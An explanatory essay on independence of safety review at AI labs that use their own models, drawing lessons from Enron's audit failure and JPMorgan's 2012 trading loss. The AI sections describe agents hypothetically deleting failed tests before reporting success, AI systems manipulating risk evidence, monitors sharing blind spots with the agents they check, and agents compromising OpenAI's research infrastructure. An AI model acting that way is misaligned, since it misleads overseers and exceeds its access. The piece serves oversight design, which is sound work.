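# Keeping safety review independent inside AI labs that rely on their own models

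## What independent safety review is, and what a lab's reviewers depend on

Safety review at an AI company is the work of staff who check what other teams build and decide. They test new models for dangerous abilities, protect the company's systems from intruders, and verify whether the safeguards that managers describe work. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, use this work when they decide whether to train a model further, use it internally or release it. The review is independent to the extent that reviewers can choose what to examine, reach a conclusion and report it without being controlled by the people they review.

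Banks and space agencies have had to arrange independent review for decades. AI labs have an extra difficulty because their reviewers increasingly use the models under review to read and test, with software the developers wrote and on computers the developers also want to use.

### The people who do the reviewing

Evaluation teams run the tests. For instance, they might put a model through a series of simulated break-ins and use the results to estimate what a malicious user could do with it. The European Union has a voluntary code for developers of general-purpose AI, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025). Companies that sign it must give these teams suitable access to the model, including a version with few safeguards where appropriate, along with past test results, engineering help, computing power and time. The code describes 20 business days as an appropriate amount of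 time for most risks.

Security staff protect the trained model from theft and watch for misuse by insiders, which now include AI agents as well as people. Labs run many of their models as agents, which carry out tasks over many steps using software tools. Each agent leaves a transcript, a record of its actions and written reasoning, and reading transcripts has become a large part of the security staff's job.

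Safety review also involves executives and directors higher up. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy makes one staff member, the Responsible Scaling Officer, responsible for carrying out the company's safety commitments. Anthropic's experts draft risk reports, which are written arguments about how dangerous the company's models are and whether its safeguards suffice. The reports then go to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that has a say in choosing the directors.

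Many large companies also have an internal audit team, which tests the company's controls and reports to the board. Schuett (2023), in *AGI labs need an internal audit function*, found such teams at banks, airlines and the big technology companies, but OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not seem to have them, judging from public information.

The usual scheme for dividing these jobs is the three lines model, which the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) revised in July 2026. Mims (2026) describes the lines in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model*. Managers and operating staff form the first line and own the risks of their daily work. Risk specialists form the second, and they advise, monitor and challenge. Internal audit is the third, and it assesses the other two without taking management decisions. In a lab, the lines would roughly be research and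 product teams, safety and risk staff, and auditors who "supervise the supervisors", as Schuett put it in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022). In practice, people do work from more than one line. The IIA's *Statements of Position* call for safeguards when a chief auditor takes on second-line duties, since that person could end up auditing their own work.

### Self-review and the three kinds of independence

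Self-review means judging work that one helped produce. Even an honest reviewer who made a wrong assumption while building a safeguard will quite likely make it again while testing the safeguard. Software engineers who check critical programs, at NASA and elsewhere, guard against this by asking for technical, managerial and financial independence.

A reviewer has technical independence when it uses its own people, methods and tools, or has tested the tools it shares with the developer. Code review at Anthropic is a hard case. *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 Anthropic essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, reports that Claude writes most of the company's code and that an automated reviewer, also Claude, reads every proposed change before it can merge. The code's author and its reviewer therefore come from the same family of models. Anthropic tested the reviewer on past claude.ai incidents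 and found that it would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind them. But the essay describes those bugs as the mistakes of expert human engineers, so the test does not show how well Claude catches its own mistakes.

Managerial independence means that reviewers choose what to examine and answer to someone other than the manager of the work under review. Under the European code's preferred arrangement, the executive who monitors risk must not also run research or product development. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk report is adequate. The board and the trust then receive the decision, the report and the comments of internal critics, so directors usually see the criticism after the chief executive has ruled on it. The board and the trust must approve the report themselves only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on comparison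 with the risks other developers already impose. Anthropic separates the roles further when staff complain that it has broken its own policy. They can take the complaint to an executive who does not report to the Responsible Scaling Officer, and a director also receives it if it concerns that officer.

A reviewer is financially independent when the team under review does not control its budget, including its computing power. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer oversees whether the safety policy gets sufficient resources, so on paper, research managers do not decide that question. It is harder for a written policy to ensure that an evaluator gets enough processors in the week before a launch.

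A reviewer can have some of these three kinds of independence without the others. For example, an auditor who reports to the board and has a protected budget has the second and third kinds, but lacks the first if they read transcripts with an untested copy of the lab's own model.

### How far the labs rely on their own models

Before February 2025, when Anthropic released its programming agent Claude Code, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code the company merged. By May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80%. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Favaro and Clark warn that lines of code measure quantity over quality, and they call the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". When Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff in March, the median respondent estimated that they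 produced about four times as much as they would without AI, an estimate the company also thinks is somewhat high.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also said AI writes about 80% of his company's code, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI president says AI is now writing 80% of the company’s code* (2026), which notes that the evidence on productivity remains contested. OpenAI's later *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August its research organisation was getting 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Before June, the agents had run for less total time than the humans worked. The median researcher was using more than $600 of model computation a day at the prices outside customers pay, and a researcher at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000.

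OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that Codex, the company's coding agent, produces 99.8% of the weekly output tokens (the fragments of text a model writes) generated within the company. This figure measures which AI product the staff use, not the share of their work that AI does.

People still set research priorities at OpenAI and decide whether to release a system. Very little of what the agents write is high-level planning, and more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention. But the volume of agent work is already a problem for reviewers. If one in ten OpenAI researchers did nothing but review, and the agents' output stayed the same, each reviewer would face 31 days' worth of agent work every day. Anthropic has found that human code review has become a bottleneck.

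### What reviewers get from the teams they check

Nobody can read all of that, so a reviewer gives the transcripts to a model and reads what it flags. Anthropic plans to use AI to analyse its critical development activities for security threats and for worrying behaviour by insiders, human or artificial. But the model reading the transcripts and the agents that produced them may have had much the same training. For example, agents might pick up a habit of deleting failed tests before they report success, and the reading model might classify this as ordinary tidying. It would then flag very little, and the reviewer would conclude that the habit is rare, even though everyone involved had acted in good faith. A shared blind spot is a fault like this one, which developer and reviewer both miss because they use the same model, tool or assumption. Anthropic describes a worse possibility in its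 recommendations for the whole industry. Highly capable AI systems might do much of the analysis behind a risk assessment and also be good at manipulating evidence, so Anthropic says analysts should take seriously the chance that key evidence is suspect.

Both labs already use AI judges to measure how often their agents succeed. Anthropic has checked at least one such judge for bias. The company took 129 moments at which a researcher had gone in the wrong direction, asked various Claude models for a next step, and had a separate Claude decide whether the model's step or the human's was better. The best model won 64% of the time. On another 127 moments, at which the human's next step had been strong, the models won only about 20% of the time. The judge therefore does not simply favour models over humans, but the check could have missed a smaller bias because Claude judged both sets.

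Tools and logs can also distort a finding in more ordinary ways. Evaluators test a model inside a program that sets the tasks, supplies the tools and scores the answers, and a bug in that program will often make the model look weaker than it is. The European code requires engineering support for evaluators partly for this reason. People seldom look hard for a bug behind a low score on a dangerous skill, because the low score is welcome news. Logs can also have gaps. OpenAI's figures on coding agents cover "most, but not all" usage because the tools change so quickly, and a reviewer who samples from the same logs will miss the same activity. It also matters who can access the logs. In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it temporarily shut down the service that ran its training environments. After a compromise like that, a reviewer has to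 establish that the records are intact before drawing conclusions from them.

Computing power limits how many times an evaluator can run a test, which can determine whether they detect rare behaviour. If a model does something dangerous once in a thousand runs, an evaluator with only enough computing power for 300 runs has a 74% chance of never seeing it. With 3,000 runs, the chance falls to 5%. An evaluator could truthfully report finding nothing after either number of runs.

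Competition for processors is constant, so some research team always has a use for the processor time a reviewer requests. On 7 August OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model after preliminary evidence that it might have critical hacking abilities. Over the next week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models in one type of training fell by 59.2%, and about 85% of the freed computing power went to other models. A lab can still direct computing power to safety when its leaders insist. Between 20 July and 6 August, tests of safety and security improvements used most of the processors devoted to Astra-class experiments.

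Reviewers also depend on the lab's records and on the people who explain them. A transcript or a chart of test scores often makes sense only after an engineer has explained it, and the engineer explains it as the team understands it. If the reviewer asks which records matter, the team's answer will reflect its own idea of where the problem lies. Schuett describes a more self-interested case, in which a head of research whose career would gain from a launch plays down the risks to the board. A reviewer who needs the team's goodwill to keep getting access may also ask gentler questions, perhaps without noticing.

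Some records are closed even to a lab's own employees. Anthropic used to share its full risk reports with all staff who held regular clearance. Since July 2026, it has promised the full text to at least 200 employees, and the rest may get a lightly redacted version. Anthropic cited the sensitivity of some information and the company's growth. Those reasons are reasonable, but employees who get the redacted version cannot object to material they haven't seen.

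People may also have fewer chances to learn informally what is going wrong by overhearing colleagues ask for help. At OpenAI, researchers now post less in a main internal channel for technical help, and one team has stopped holding its office hours, because people take their problems to agents instead.

### The case for using the lab's models and systems

A reviewer could avoid all of these dependencies by using another company's models, separately written software and only published information, but would probably learn very little.

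Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, use the term "oversight gap" for the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. They think automation could narrow the gap because agents leave logs and written reasoning that make their work easier to audit than a person's, companies can monitor agents more continuously than human staff would accept, and AI tools may do some of the checking better or more cheaply than people can. They think it could also widen the gap, because there is more output to check and researchers who no longer write code may lose the close knowledge they need to spot errors in it. A reviewer who refuses to use AI still faces these problems but gets none of the help.

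Review can also fail because reviewers know too little, even if they are independent. Under the European code, evaluators must test a model with tools and software at least equivalent to those its users will have, because a weaker set-up would understate what the model can do. An independent evaluator who insisted on using home-made tools might conclude that the model is safer than it is. Schuett makes a similar point about auditors. Outside auditors usually see a company at one moment, and a lab may not trust them with its sensitive research, while internal auditors are there all the time and understand the company better.

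Technical independence therefore allows shared tools, provided the reviewer has tested them. A reviewer can plant known faults in a batch of transcripts and count how many the lab's model flags, though this covers only the faults somebody thought to plant. A person can also read a random sample of what the model passed as harmless, but small samples catch little. The European code obliges companies to give regulators at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation, and regulators can ask for more. A fault that occurs in one run in a hundred would turn up in five samples about 5% of the time. A lab can also go back over finished work to see what its reviewers missed, as Anthropic did with its old bugs. Chan and colleagues rate this as the most laborious of the oversight measures they recommend to companies.

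## Enron, Arthur Andersen and the audit rules that followed

Financial auditors have always depended on the companies they check. A listed company must publish accounts that an outside accounting firm has examined. The firm works from the company's records, often through the company's software, and the company pays its fee. The US Congress set new limits on this dependence after Enron, an energy trader that was then the country's seventh-largest listed company, declared bankruptcy on 2 December 2001.

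### Three jobs for one client

Arthur Andersen, one of the world's largest accounting firms, audited Enron's published accounts while also doing internal audit work for Enron and selling it consulting. *The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse*, a 2002 report by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, describes this arrangement, which Enron called "an integrated audit". In 2000 Enron paid Andersen about $52 million, of which about $27 million was for consulting and $25 million for auditing.

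Some of Andersen's consulting was on deals it then had to audit. Enron's chief financial officer ran private investment funds, called LJM, that traded with Enron. Enron and one of these funds set up four entities, known as the Raptors, to absorb losses on Enron's investments. The fund put $30 million into each and was promised about $40 million back within six months, so in practice the Raptors relied on Enron's own stock to cover those losses. They ran into credit problems within months. Andersen earned about $1.3 million for advising on the Raptors from their creation to their closure. In 2001 it decided that the accounting method it had recommended for them broke the accounting rules, and the correction reduced Enron's shareholder equity by $1.2 billion.

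Robert Jaedicke, who chaired the board's audit committee for more than ten years, told the subcommittee that Enron benefited from auditors who followed the business daily and helped design its most complex transactions. Such auditors probably do understand the transactions better than a stranger would. Andersen's staff understood the Raptors well enough to raise repeated concerns about them internally, but according to the directors, the firm never told the board.

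Andersen had reasons to keep quiet. In February 2001 it discussed whether to keep Enron as a client. CNNMoney (2002) reported an internal email that listed the $100 million in fees Andersen could earn by staying as a primary consideration. Andersen stayed, and in March, at Enron's request, it removed a senior partner, Carl Bass, from overseeing the Enron work. The directors said they knew nothing of this. They had made little effort to find out, since Jaedicke rarely spoke to Andersen outside official meetings and none of the other committee members interviewed had ever done so. The committee did review Andersen's independence every year, but Jaedicke told a senator that he had never known an auditor to admit to being too close to management, because auditors who did that "would not last very long".

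Enron's board commissioned its own inquiry. The resulting *Report of Investigation* (Powers, Troubh and Winokur, 2002) concluded that Andersen appeared to have failed in its professional duties, including its duty to warn the board about weak controls over deals with related parties. Andersen called the report "nothing more than a self-review" (CNNMoney, *Enron scathed in report*, 2002). The complaint had some basis, because Winokur was an Enron director who had chaired the board's finance committee.

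Outside investigators also criticised the arrangement. The Senate subcommittee found that the board had failed to ensure Andersen's independence. Neal Batson, an examiner appointed by the bankruptcy court, found "professional negligence" by the firm, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Enron Examiner Says Lay Is Liable*, but Andersen denied it. In *Andersen Statement, 2 February 2002* (Accountancy Age, 2002), the firm admitted one error of judgement about a partnership and said that Enron had withheld information about another. Batson agreed that Enron's executives had often hidden information from Andersen, but he still blamed it for overlooking obvious risks. When Andersen went out of business, 28,000 people lost their jobs, according to the Levin Center's *Portraits in Oversight*.

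### The Sarbanes-Oxley Act

In July 2002 the U.S. Congress passed the *Sarbanes-Oxley Act*. Its audit provisions address several ways an auditor can depend on a client.

| Section | What it requires | Dependence it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| 201 | An audit firm may not sell an audit client eight kinds of service, including bookkeeping, valuation, internal audit and the design of financial information systems | The auditor's stake in its own earlier work and in fees for other work |
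| 202 | The board's audit committee must approve other services in advance | Managers' power to reward the auditor with extra business |
| 203 | The partner who leads the audit and the partner who reviews it must step down after five years | Personal loyalty to a long-standing client |
| 204 | The auditor must tell the committee which alternative accounting treatments it discussed with managers, and which it prefers | Managers' control over what directors hear |
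| 206 | A firm may not audit a company whose chief executive or finance chief worked on its audit for that firm in the year before the new audit began | Auditors' hopes of a job with the client, and their ties to former colleagues |
| 301 | A committee of independent directors must appoint, pay and oversee the auditor | Managers' power to hire and dismiss the auditor |
| 303 | Company officers may not fraudulently pressure or mislead the auditor in order to make the accounts misleading | The auditor's reliance on managers for information and cooperation |

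Section 201 would have outlawed Enron's integrated audit, but an audit firm can still sell a company other services, such as tax advice, if the company's audit committee approves them in advance. The act waives advance approval for small services that cost no more than 5% of what the company pays its auditor that year. For Enron in 2000, that limit would have been $2.6 million, twice Andersen's whole fee for its work on the Raptors. But that work would probably have failed the exception's other two conditions. The company must not have recognised the work as a non-audit service when it hired the auditor, and the committee must approve it before the audit ends.

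The five-year limit applies to partners, so a firm can keep a client for decades by changing the partners in charge. Congress ordered a study of whether companies should also have to change firms. The US General Accounting Office reported in 2003 that requiring this might not be the most efficient way to strengthen independence, given the cost and the knowledge lost when a firm leaves. Most of the largest audit firms expected the first year's audit after a change to cost over 20% more.

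Section 301 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act makes the audit committee, rather than the managers, the auditor's client, and the company must provide whatever funding the committee thinks appropriate. Committee members may not take consulting fees from the company. Enron had paid one of its directors, John Urquhart, $493,914 for consulting in 2000. The committee must also let employees report accounting concerns anonymously. Section 303 covers only fraudulent influence intended to make the accounts materially misleading, so a company that asks for a different partner, as Enron did, would not obviously break it.

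### The SEC's independence test

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, also applies a general test of auditor independence, Rule 2-01. It tightened the rule in November 2000, citing an "increasingly complex web" of business ties between accounting firms and their audit clients. An accountant fails the test if they are not "capable of exercising objective and impartial judgment", or if a reasonable investor who knew all the relevant facts would conclude that they are not. The SEC looks first at whether a relationship gives the auditor and client a shared or conflicting interest, makes the auditor check its own work, has the auditor act as the client's manager or employee, or makes the auditor an advocate for the client.

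*Qualifications of accountants* (2021), in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires auditors to be independent "both in fact and in appearance". Appearance matters because investors cannot observe an auditor's state of mind, but they can see whether the audit firm earns more from consulting than from the audit.

A list of specific prohibitions follows the general test. The SEC staff's *The Critical Importance of the General Standard of Auditor Independence* (2022) warns firms against treating that list as a checklist and ignoring everything else, and says that a company cannot make up for a violation by adding safeguards. However, the staff counted only four enforcement cases in the previous decade that rested mainly on the general test, all against Ernst & Young.

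### Whether audits improved

Statistical studies support the ban on non-audit services less strongly than the Enron case might suggest. In 2001, US companies began to publish what they paid their auditors. *The Relation between Auditors' Fees for Nonaudit Services and Earnings Management* (Frankel, Johnson and Nelson, 2002) collected these fees from 3,074 filings. Companies that bought relatively more non-audit services were more likely to just meet or narrowly beat profit forecasts, and they made larger accounting adjustments of the kind that depend on managers' estimates. Both are rough signs of manipulated profits. But *Do Nonaudit Services Compromise Auditor Independence?* (Ashbaugh, LaFond and Mayhew, 2003) adjusted for company performance and found no systematic evidence that these purchases had compromised auditors.

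*Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?* (DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam, 2002) studied 1,158 financially distressed companies and found no significant link between non-audit fees and auditors' willingness to warn that a client might not survive. *Auditor Independence, Non-Audit Services, and Restatements* (Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz, 2004) used fees from 1995 to 2000 to compare companies that had to correct their published accounts with similar companies that did not. Companies that paid their auditor more for internal audit or financial system design, two of the services Congress banned, were not significantly more likely to need corrections. Those that paid more for tax services were less likely to need them.

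The companies in all of these studies chose how much to buy, so a careful company might both buy tax advice and make fewer errors. Averages over ordinary clients are also weak evidence about a client that pays $1 million a week.

Partner rotation has had little measurable benefit either. *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure* (Gipper, Hail and Leuz, 2021) used data from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the audit regulator that Sarbanes-Oxley created. On average, the study found no decline in audit quality during a partner's five-year term and little sign that a new partner's fresh look improved quality.

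Under all of these rules, companies still pay their own auditors. *Evaluating the Modernized SEC Rules Governing Auditor Independence* (2022), published by TXCPA, the Texas accountants' society, objects to this and to companies supervising their auditors. It adds that each of the four largest accounting firms has sold audit clients services that broke the independence rules. It may be better for an audit committee to pay the auditor than for a finance chief to do so, but the committee's members are directors of the same company.

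Congress avoided this problem when it set up the PCAOB. All listed companies fund the regulator through a levy in proportion to their market value, and the fines it collects go to accounting scholarships. A similar levy could pay auditors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a comparable arrangement for pollution audits at 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Under the usual system, plants chose and paid their auditors. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements. They later added a bonus for accuracy. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants cut their emissions. The experiment cannot show how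 much of the improvement came from the payment arrangement alone, and it is easier to repeat a measurement of smoke than to check the value of an energy contract.

### When the auditor is an employee

Internal auditors cannot meet the SEC's test because they work for the company they audit. The IIA's *Global Internal Audit Standards*, in force since January 2025, give them other protections. The head of internal audit reports directly to the board. At least once a year, he or she must confirm to the board that the team is independent and report any incident that may have compromised that independence. Enron's committee carried out a similar annual review, so this one will only help if directors ask further questions.

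The standards presume that an auditor lacks objectivity about any activity they were responsible for in the previous 12 months. A team may audit something it once advised on, but the head of audit must first confirm that the advice does not impair objectivity and choose the staff accordingly. If the head of audit also runs another part of the company, someone outside the audit team must oversee any audit of that part.

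The head of audit must also tell the board when the team has too few resources and what the consequences are. The board should ask whether limits on scope, access, authority or resources are preventing the team from doing its job. Managers can still press for a small audit budget, but the board should know what the auditors could not examine.

### Evidence and software from the client

Even an auditor with no financial ties to a company has to work from its records. The PCAOB's *AS 1105*, the US standard on audit evidence, allows this. It generally treats evidence as more reliable if it comes from a knowledgeable outsider rather than from inside the company, or if auditors obtain it directly rather than indirectly. Auditors cannot conclude that a control works just by asking employees, and they cannot make up for poor evidence by collecting more of the same kind. If they rely on an expert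 the company employs, they must consider how much the company can influence the expert's judgement, and seek stronger evidence when that influence is greater.

The PCAOB amended the standard in June 2024 because auditors were increasingly using software to analyse electronic records. The changes apply to financial years starting on or after 15 December 2025. They do not lower the amount of evidence an auditor needs, as an SEC commissioner noted in the *Statement in Support of Technology-Assisted Analysis Amendments*. New paragraph .10A covers electronic information that a company receives from outside and gives to the auditor, such as a customer's purchase order. The auditor should learn where the information came from and how the company handled it, then test either whether the company changed it or the company's controls over handling it.

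Some audit firms doubted that they could comply, according to a July 2025 letter from the Center for Audit Quality (CAQ), which represents them. In September the PCAOB, their regulator, issued its *Policy Statement Regarding Implementation of Paragraph .10A of AS 1105, Audit Evidence* (2025). It will not penalise auditors for skipping the separate test if they conclude that there is no more than a "remote possibility" that changes have made the information unreliable. This saves work on low-risk documents, but it lets auditors judge how likely tampering is without separately testing for it. That is a concern because the PCAOB has found "significant and consistent rates of deficiencies" in how auditors evaluate outside evidence and test information their clients produce, as quoted in Radical Compliance's *PCAOB Alert on Company-Produced Evidence*. The PCAOB has also proposed dropping a 2024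 rule that requires the largest audit firms to hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality controls, according to Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*.

The auditor should test the accuracy and completeness of reports from the company's own systems, or test the controls over both. The auditor should also check that each report is detailed enough for its purpose. Suppose a company's customers owe it $60 million, and the auditor wants to know how much of this the company will never collect. The billing system produces a report of 4,000 unpaid invoices and how many days overdue each one is.

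To test accuracy, the auditor picks invoices from the report, finds the originals and recalculates the days. This cannot reveal an invoice that is missing from the report, so to test completeness, the auditor picks sales from the shipping records and checks that any unpaid ones appear in the report. The report's total should also match the company's ledger.

Now suppose the system counts days overdue from an invoice's last edit instead of its due date. A clerk who corrects the address on an invoice that is 200 days overdue will make it look new. Managers and auditors who rely on the report will think customers are paying on time. Software that analyses all 4,000 lines will repeat the mistake if it uses the report's figures. An auditor who checks a sample of the original invoices will find the error as soon as the sample includes an edited one.

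The auditor could instead test the controls by checking who can alter the reporting program and whether someone approved and tested each change. Those checks might miss a mistake that has been in the program since it was written, so the auditor could also enter invoices with known due dates, edit some of them and see whether the report still counts the days correctly. A safety reviewer who reads transcripts through a developer's logging system could likewise test that system by comparing sampled transcripts with what the agents actually did and by checking whether any known agent runs are missing from the log.

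## JPMorgan's 2012 trading loss and the independent checking of bank models

Banks use formulas, which they call models, to price investments and estimate risks, and they have to check these as well as their accounts. Many of these models don't involve AI. In January 2012, reviewers at JPMorgan Chase, the largest US bank, approved a model that contained an arithmetic mistake much like the one in the invoice example. The traders whose risk it measured went on to lose at least $6.2 billion.

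These traders worked in London for the bank's Chief Investment Office, which invested deposits that the bank had not lent out. They traded credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on how likely companies are to default. In the first three months of 2012 they expanded their portfolio from $51 billion to $157 billion, measured by the debt the contracts covered. The bank's own task force published a report on the losses in January 2013. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations followed in March with *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades*, named after the press's nickname for one trader, the "London Whale".

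### The new risk model

Value-at-risk is an estimate of how much a portfolio could lose over a set period, based on how prices have moved in the past. JPMorgan's version gave the one-day loss that a portfolio should exceed on only 5% of trading days.

In January 2012 the investment office's value-at-risk rose above its limit of $95 million and helped push the bank as a whole over its own limit. The office got a temporary limit of $105 million while it hurried to finish a new value-at-risk model. Its traders already thought the old model overstated their risk, and new international capital rules gave the bank another reason to replace it.

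A mathematician in the London office built the new model. He worked for the executive who supervised the traders, and that executive's results depended on taking the risks the model measured. According to the task force, he had never built a value-at-risk model before, and he asked for more support than he received. The investment office had considered and rejected using a model from the bank's investment banking division.

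The model needed approval from the bank's Model Review Group, which worked outside the investment office. Reviewers can back-test a value-at-risk model by running it on past dates and counting how often the real loss exceeded the model's figure. The model's builder told the group that the office lacked the data for a full back-test, because each day's calculation needed portfolio records going back 264 trading days. The group accepted this and tested the model on some of the days in a two-month period.

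Such a short test can easily miss a large error. Suppose a model reports half the true risk and daily results follow a bell curve. Losses will then exceed the model's figure on about 21% of days instead of 5%. Over a year of 250 trading days, a reviewer would count about 51 such losses instead of 12 or 13, and would know something was wrong. Over ten days, the reviewer would have a 36% chance of seeing one or none, which would look normal.

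The reviewers also noticed that staff ran the model by hand through a set of spreadsheets, and called the process "error prone". They still approved the model on 30 January, with a plan for the investment office to automate the calculation. Neither the reviewers nor the office's risk staff checked whether it had done so.

Staff were still copying and pasting figures from one spreadsheet to another. One formula measured how far a rate had moved. The builder had meant to divide the change by the average of the old and new rates, but the spreadsheet divided it by their sum, which made movements look half as large as they were. For a rise from 100 to 104, it gave 2.0% (4 divided by 204) instead of 3.9% (4 divided by 102). The task force thought this error had probably lowered the value-at-risk figure, though the office had also expected the new method itself to give lower figures.

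When the investment office switched models, its value-at-risk fell from $132 million to $66 million. The office was back under its limit, and the traders could keep adding to their positions. In April JPMorgan told investors that the office's value-at-risk had averaged $67 million in the first quarter. On 10 May, after going back to the old model, it revised the average to $129 million.

Managers had other warnings. Around the start of March, a different risk measure put the portfolio's possible loss over a year at $6.3 billion, close to what the traders eventually lost. The investment office's chief market risk officer dismissed that figure as "garbage". The office also breached its risk limits more than 330 times between January and April.

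### How the bank checked the traders' prices

The traders also supplied the prices that determined their reported profits and losses. Their contracts did not trade on an exchange, so each had a range of plausible values, between what dealers would pay for it and what they would charge. Until January 2012 the traders had generally recorded the midpoint. As losses grew, they started to record other values in the range that made the losses look smaller. A junior trader tracked the difference between the recorded values and the midpoints in a spreadsheet. By 16 March the desk had reported losses of $161 million for the year, which would have been $593 million at midpoint prices.

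The investment office had a valuation control group that compared the traders' prices with outside quotes at the end of each month and accepted those that fell within a tolerance band. This check would catch a wildly wrong price for a single contract, but traders could pass it by choosing a favorable price within the band for every contract. An average advantage of 0.3% on a $157 billion portfolio is worth about $470 million.

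In May the bank's controllers reviewed the prices from the end of March. They calculated that midpoint prices would have added about $512 million to the losses, but still concluded that the traders' prices were acceptable. Two months later JPMorgan reduced its first-quarter profit by $459 million, because recorded phone calls and other evidence made it doubt that the traders had priced the contracts in good faith. In 2013 US prosecutors charged a trader and his supervisor with hiding losses, but they dropped the case in 2017.

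The firms on the other side of the trades provided a more independent check. The collateral each side hands over depends on the contract's current value, so prices that favoured JPMorgan hurt these firms. They objected, and by April the disputed amounts had reached $690 million. Most of the disputes ended after JPMorgan made its investment office price contracts as its investment bank did, using an independent pricing service.

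### Effective challenge

US regulators had told banks how to check their models nine months before JPMorgan approved this one. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued the *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), usually known by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7. It centers on "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and get it changed.

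Effective challenge depends on reviewers' incentives, competence and influence. Reviewers have a stronger incentive to criticise a model when they are separate from its developers and when the bank's pay and culture support criticism. They need enough technical skill to analyse the model. They also need influence, which comes from formal authority, standing within the bank and the support of senior managers. For example, a skilled mathematician who finds an error but cannot stop traders from using the model has the competence but lacks the influence.

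The Federal Reserve and OCC did not expect a model's users to criticise it enough. They pointed out that users are less likely to challenge a result that gives them an advantage, and may think a model is safe simply because its results look favourable. Staff in JPMorgan's investment office behaved this way. They questioned the old model's high figures and dismissed the $6.3 billion estimate, but examined the new model's low figures much less closely.

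The Federal Reserve wrote in its letter introducing the guidance that people who validate a model should generally have no stake in whether it passes. But SR 11-7 allows developers and users to do some of the validation if an independent party critically reviews their work and does further checks. Developers often know best which data went into a model and where its assumptions are weakest. The regulators saw independence as a way to get incentives right, and they wanted to judge it by what reviewers did and found as well as by whom they reported to.

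Under this rule, JPMorgan's reviewers could use a back-test from the model's builder, but they should also have looked for the missing portfolio records elsewhere in the bank or refused to approve the model until somebody had assembled them. They could have found the division error by entering two rates and checking the result by hand.

### Why the guidance did not prevent the loss

In its formal structure, JPMorgan already had much of what the guidance recommended, since its model reviewers did not work for the traders. But the reviewers relied on the builder's account of what data existed, and they did not make sure that the office automated the calculation. The guidance had warned banks that errors can arise at any stage from design to implementation, that a single test is rarely enough, and that models need substantial investment in supporting systems.

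According to the magazine CFO, JPMorgan's task force found that some of the investment office's risk managers did not feel independent enough to challenge the office's practices. The office's risk committee met infrequently, and its new chief risk officer was still learning the job while the traders built up the positions that later caused the losses. The bank admitted in an earlier summary of the task force's work, *CIO Task Force Update* (2012), that the office's judgement, execution and escalation of problems had been poor.

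Supervisors had a chance to intervene too. OCC examiners worked inside the bank, and JPMorgan had told the OCC that a new model would sharply reduce the Chief Investment Office's value-at-risk. The Senate subcommittee criticised the examiners for not following up. It also found that JPMorgan had failed to get the OCC approval it needed for the new model.

A correct value-at-risk figure might not have prevented the loss either. It would have shown that the office was still over its limit, but managers had already responded to one breach by raising the limit, and they had tolerated hundreds of breaches of other limits. Effective challenge depends on managers being willing to reduce a position that looks profitable when a reviewer objects.

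JPMorgan later tightened its review of models, including how staff put them into use, and strengthened its checks on prices. It gave the investment office more detailed risk limits and, according to the CFO, returned the office to its core job of managing the bank's assets and liabilities. The head of the office left, and the bank took back pay from several of those involved. In January 2013 the OCC ordered improvements to the bank's model controls, valuation and internal audit. JPMorgan paid about $920 million to four US and British regulators that September, and another $100 million to the US derivatives regulator in October.

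### The 2026 replacement

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures bank deposits, replaced SR 11-7 with new guidance, SR 26-2. The law firm Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) notes that banks and their service providers had relied heavily on the old guidance.

The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, keeps effective challenge but states its conditions differently. Reviewers need appropriate expertise, "sufficient independence to maintain objectivity", and enough standing and influence to get changes made. The regulators no longer tell banks that validators should generally have no stake in the result. They now say the quality of validation depends on how rigorous and effective the review is, rather than on how a bank organises its risk staff.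 They still advise banks to watch for conflicts of interest, such as misaligned incentives between developers and validators.

This change is partly consistent with JPMorgan's case, where a separate review group still approved a faulty model. But an outsider can check whom a reviewer reports to more easily than whether the review was rigorous. A bank that lets developers validate their own models could now argue that the validation was thorough, and an examiner would have to study it closely to disagree.

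Under the new guidance, banks should generally validate a model before using it, but they may start earlier if an "urgent business need" requires it. In that case they should tell the people affected about the model's limitations and consider controls such as limits on its use. JPMorgan's investment office was in a hurry to adopt its new model because it had breached a risk limit, and the new model removed the breach. A bank in that position would now have reason to keep the old limit in force, or to run both models side by side, until the validators had finished.

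The regulators also narrowed the definition of a model to exclude simple spreadsheet arithmetic and software that follows fixed rules not based on statistical, economic or financial theory. JPMorgan's value-at-risk model would still count, because it used statistics to estimate losses. A spreadsheet that only checked whether traders' prices fell within a fixed band probably would not, even though a mistake in it could hide a large loss.

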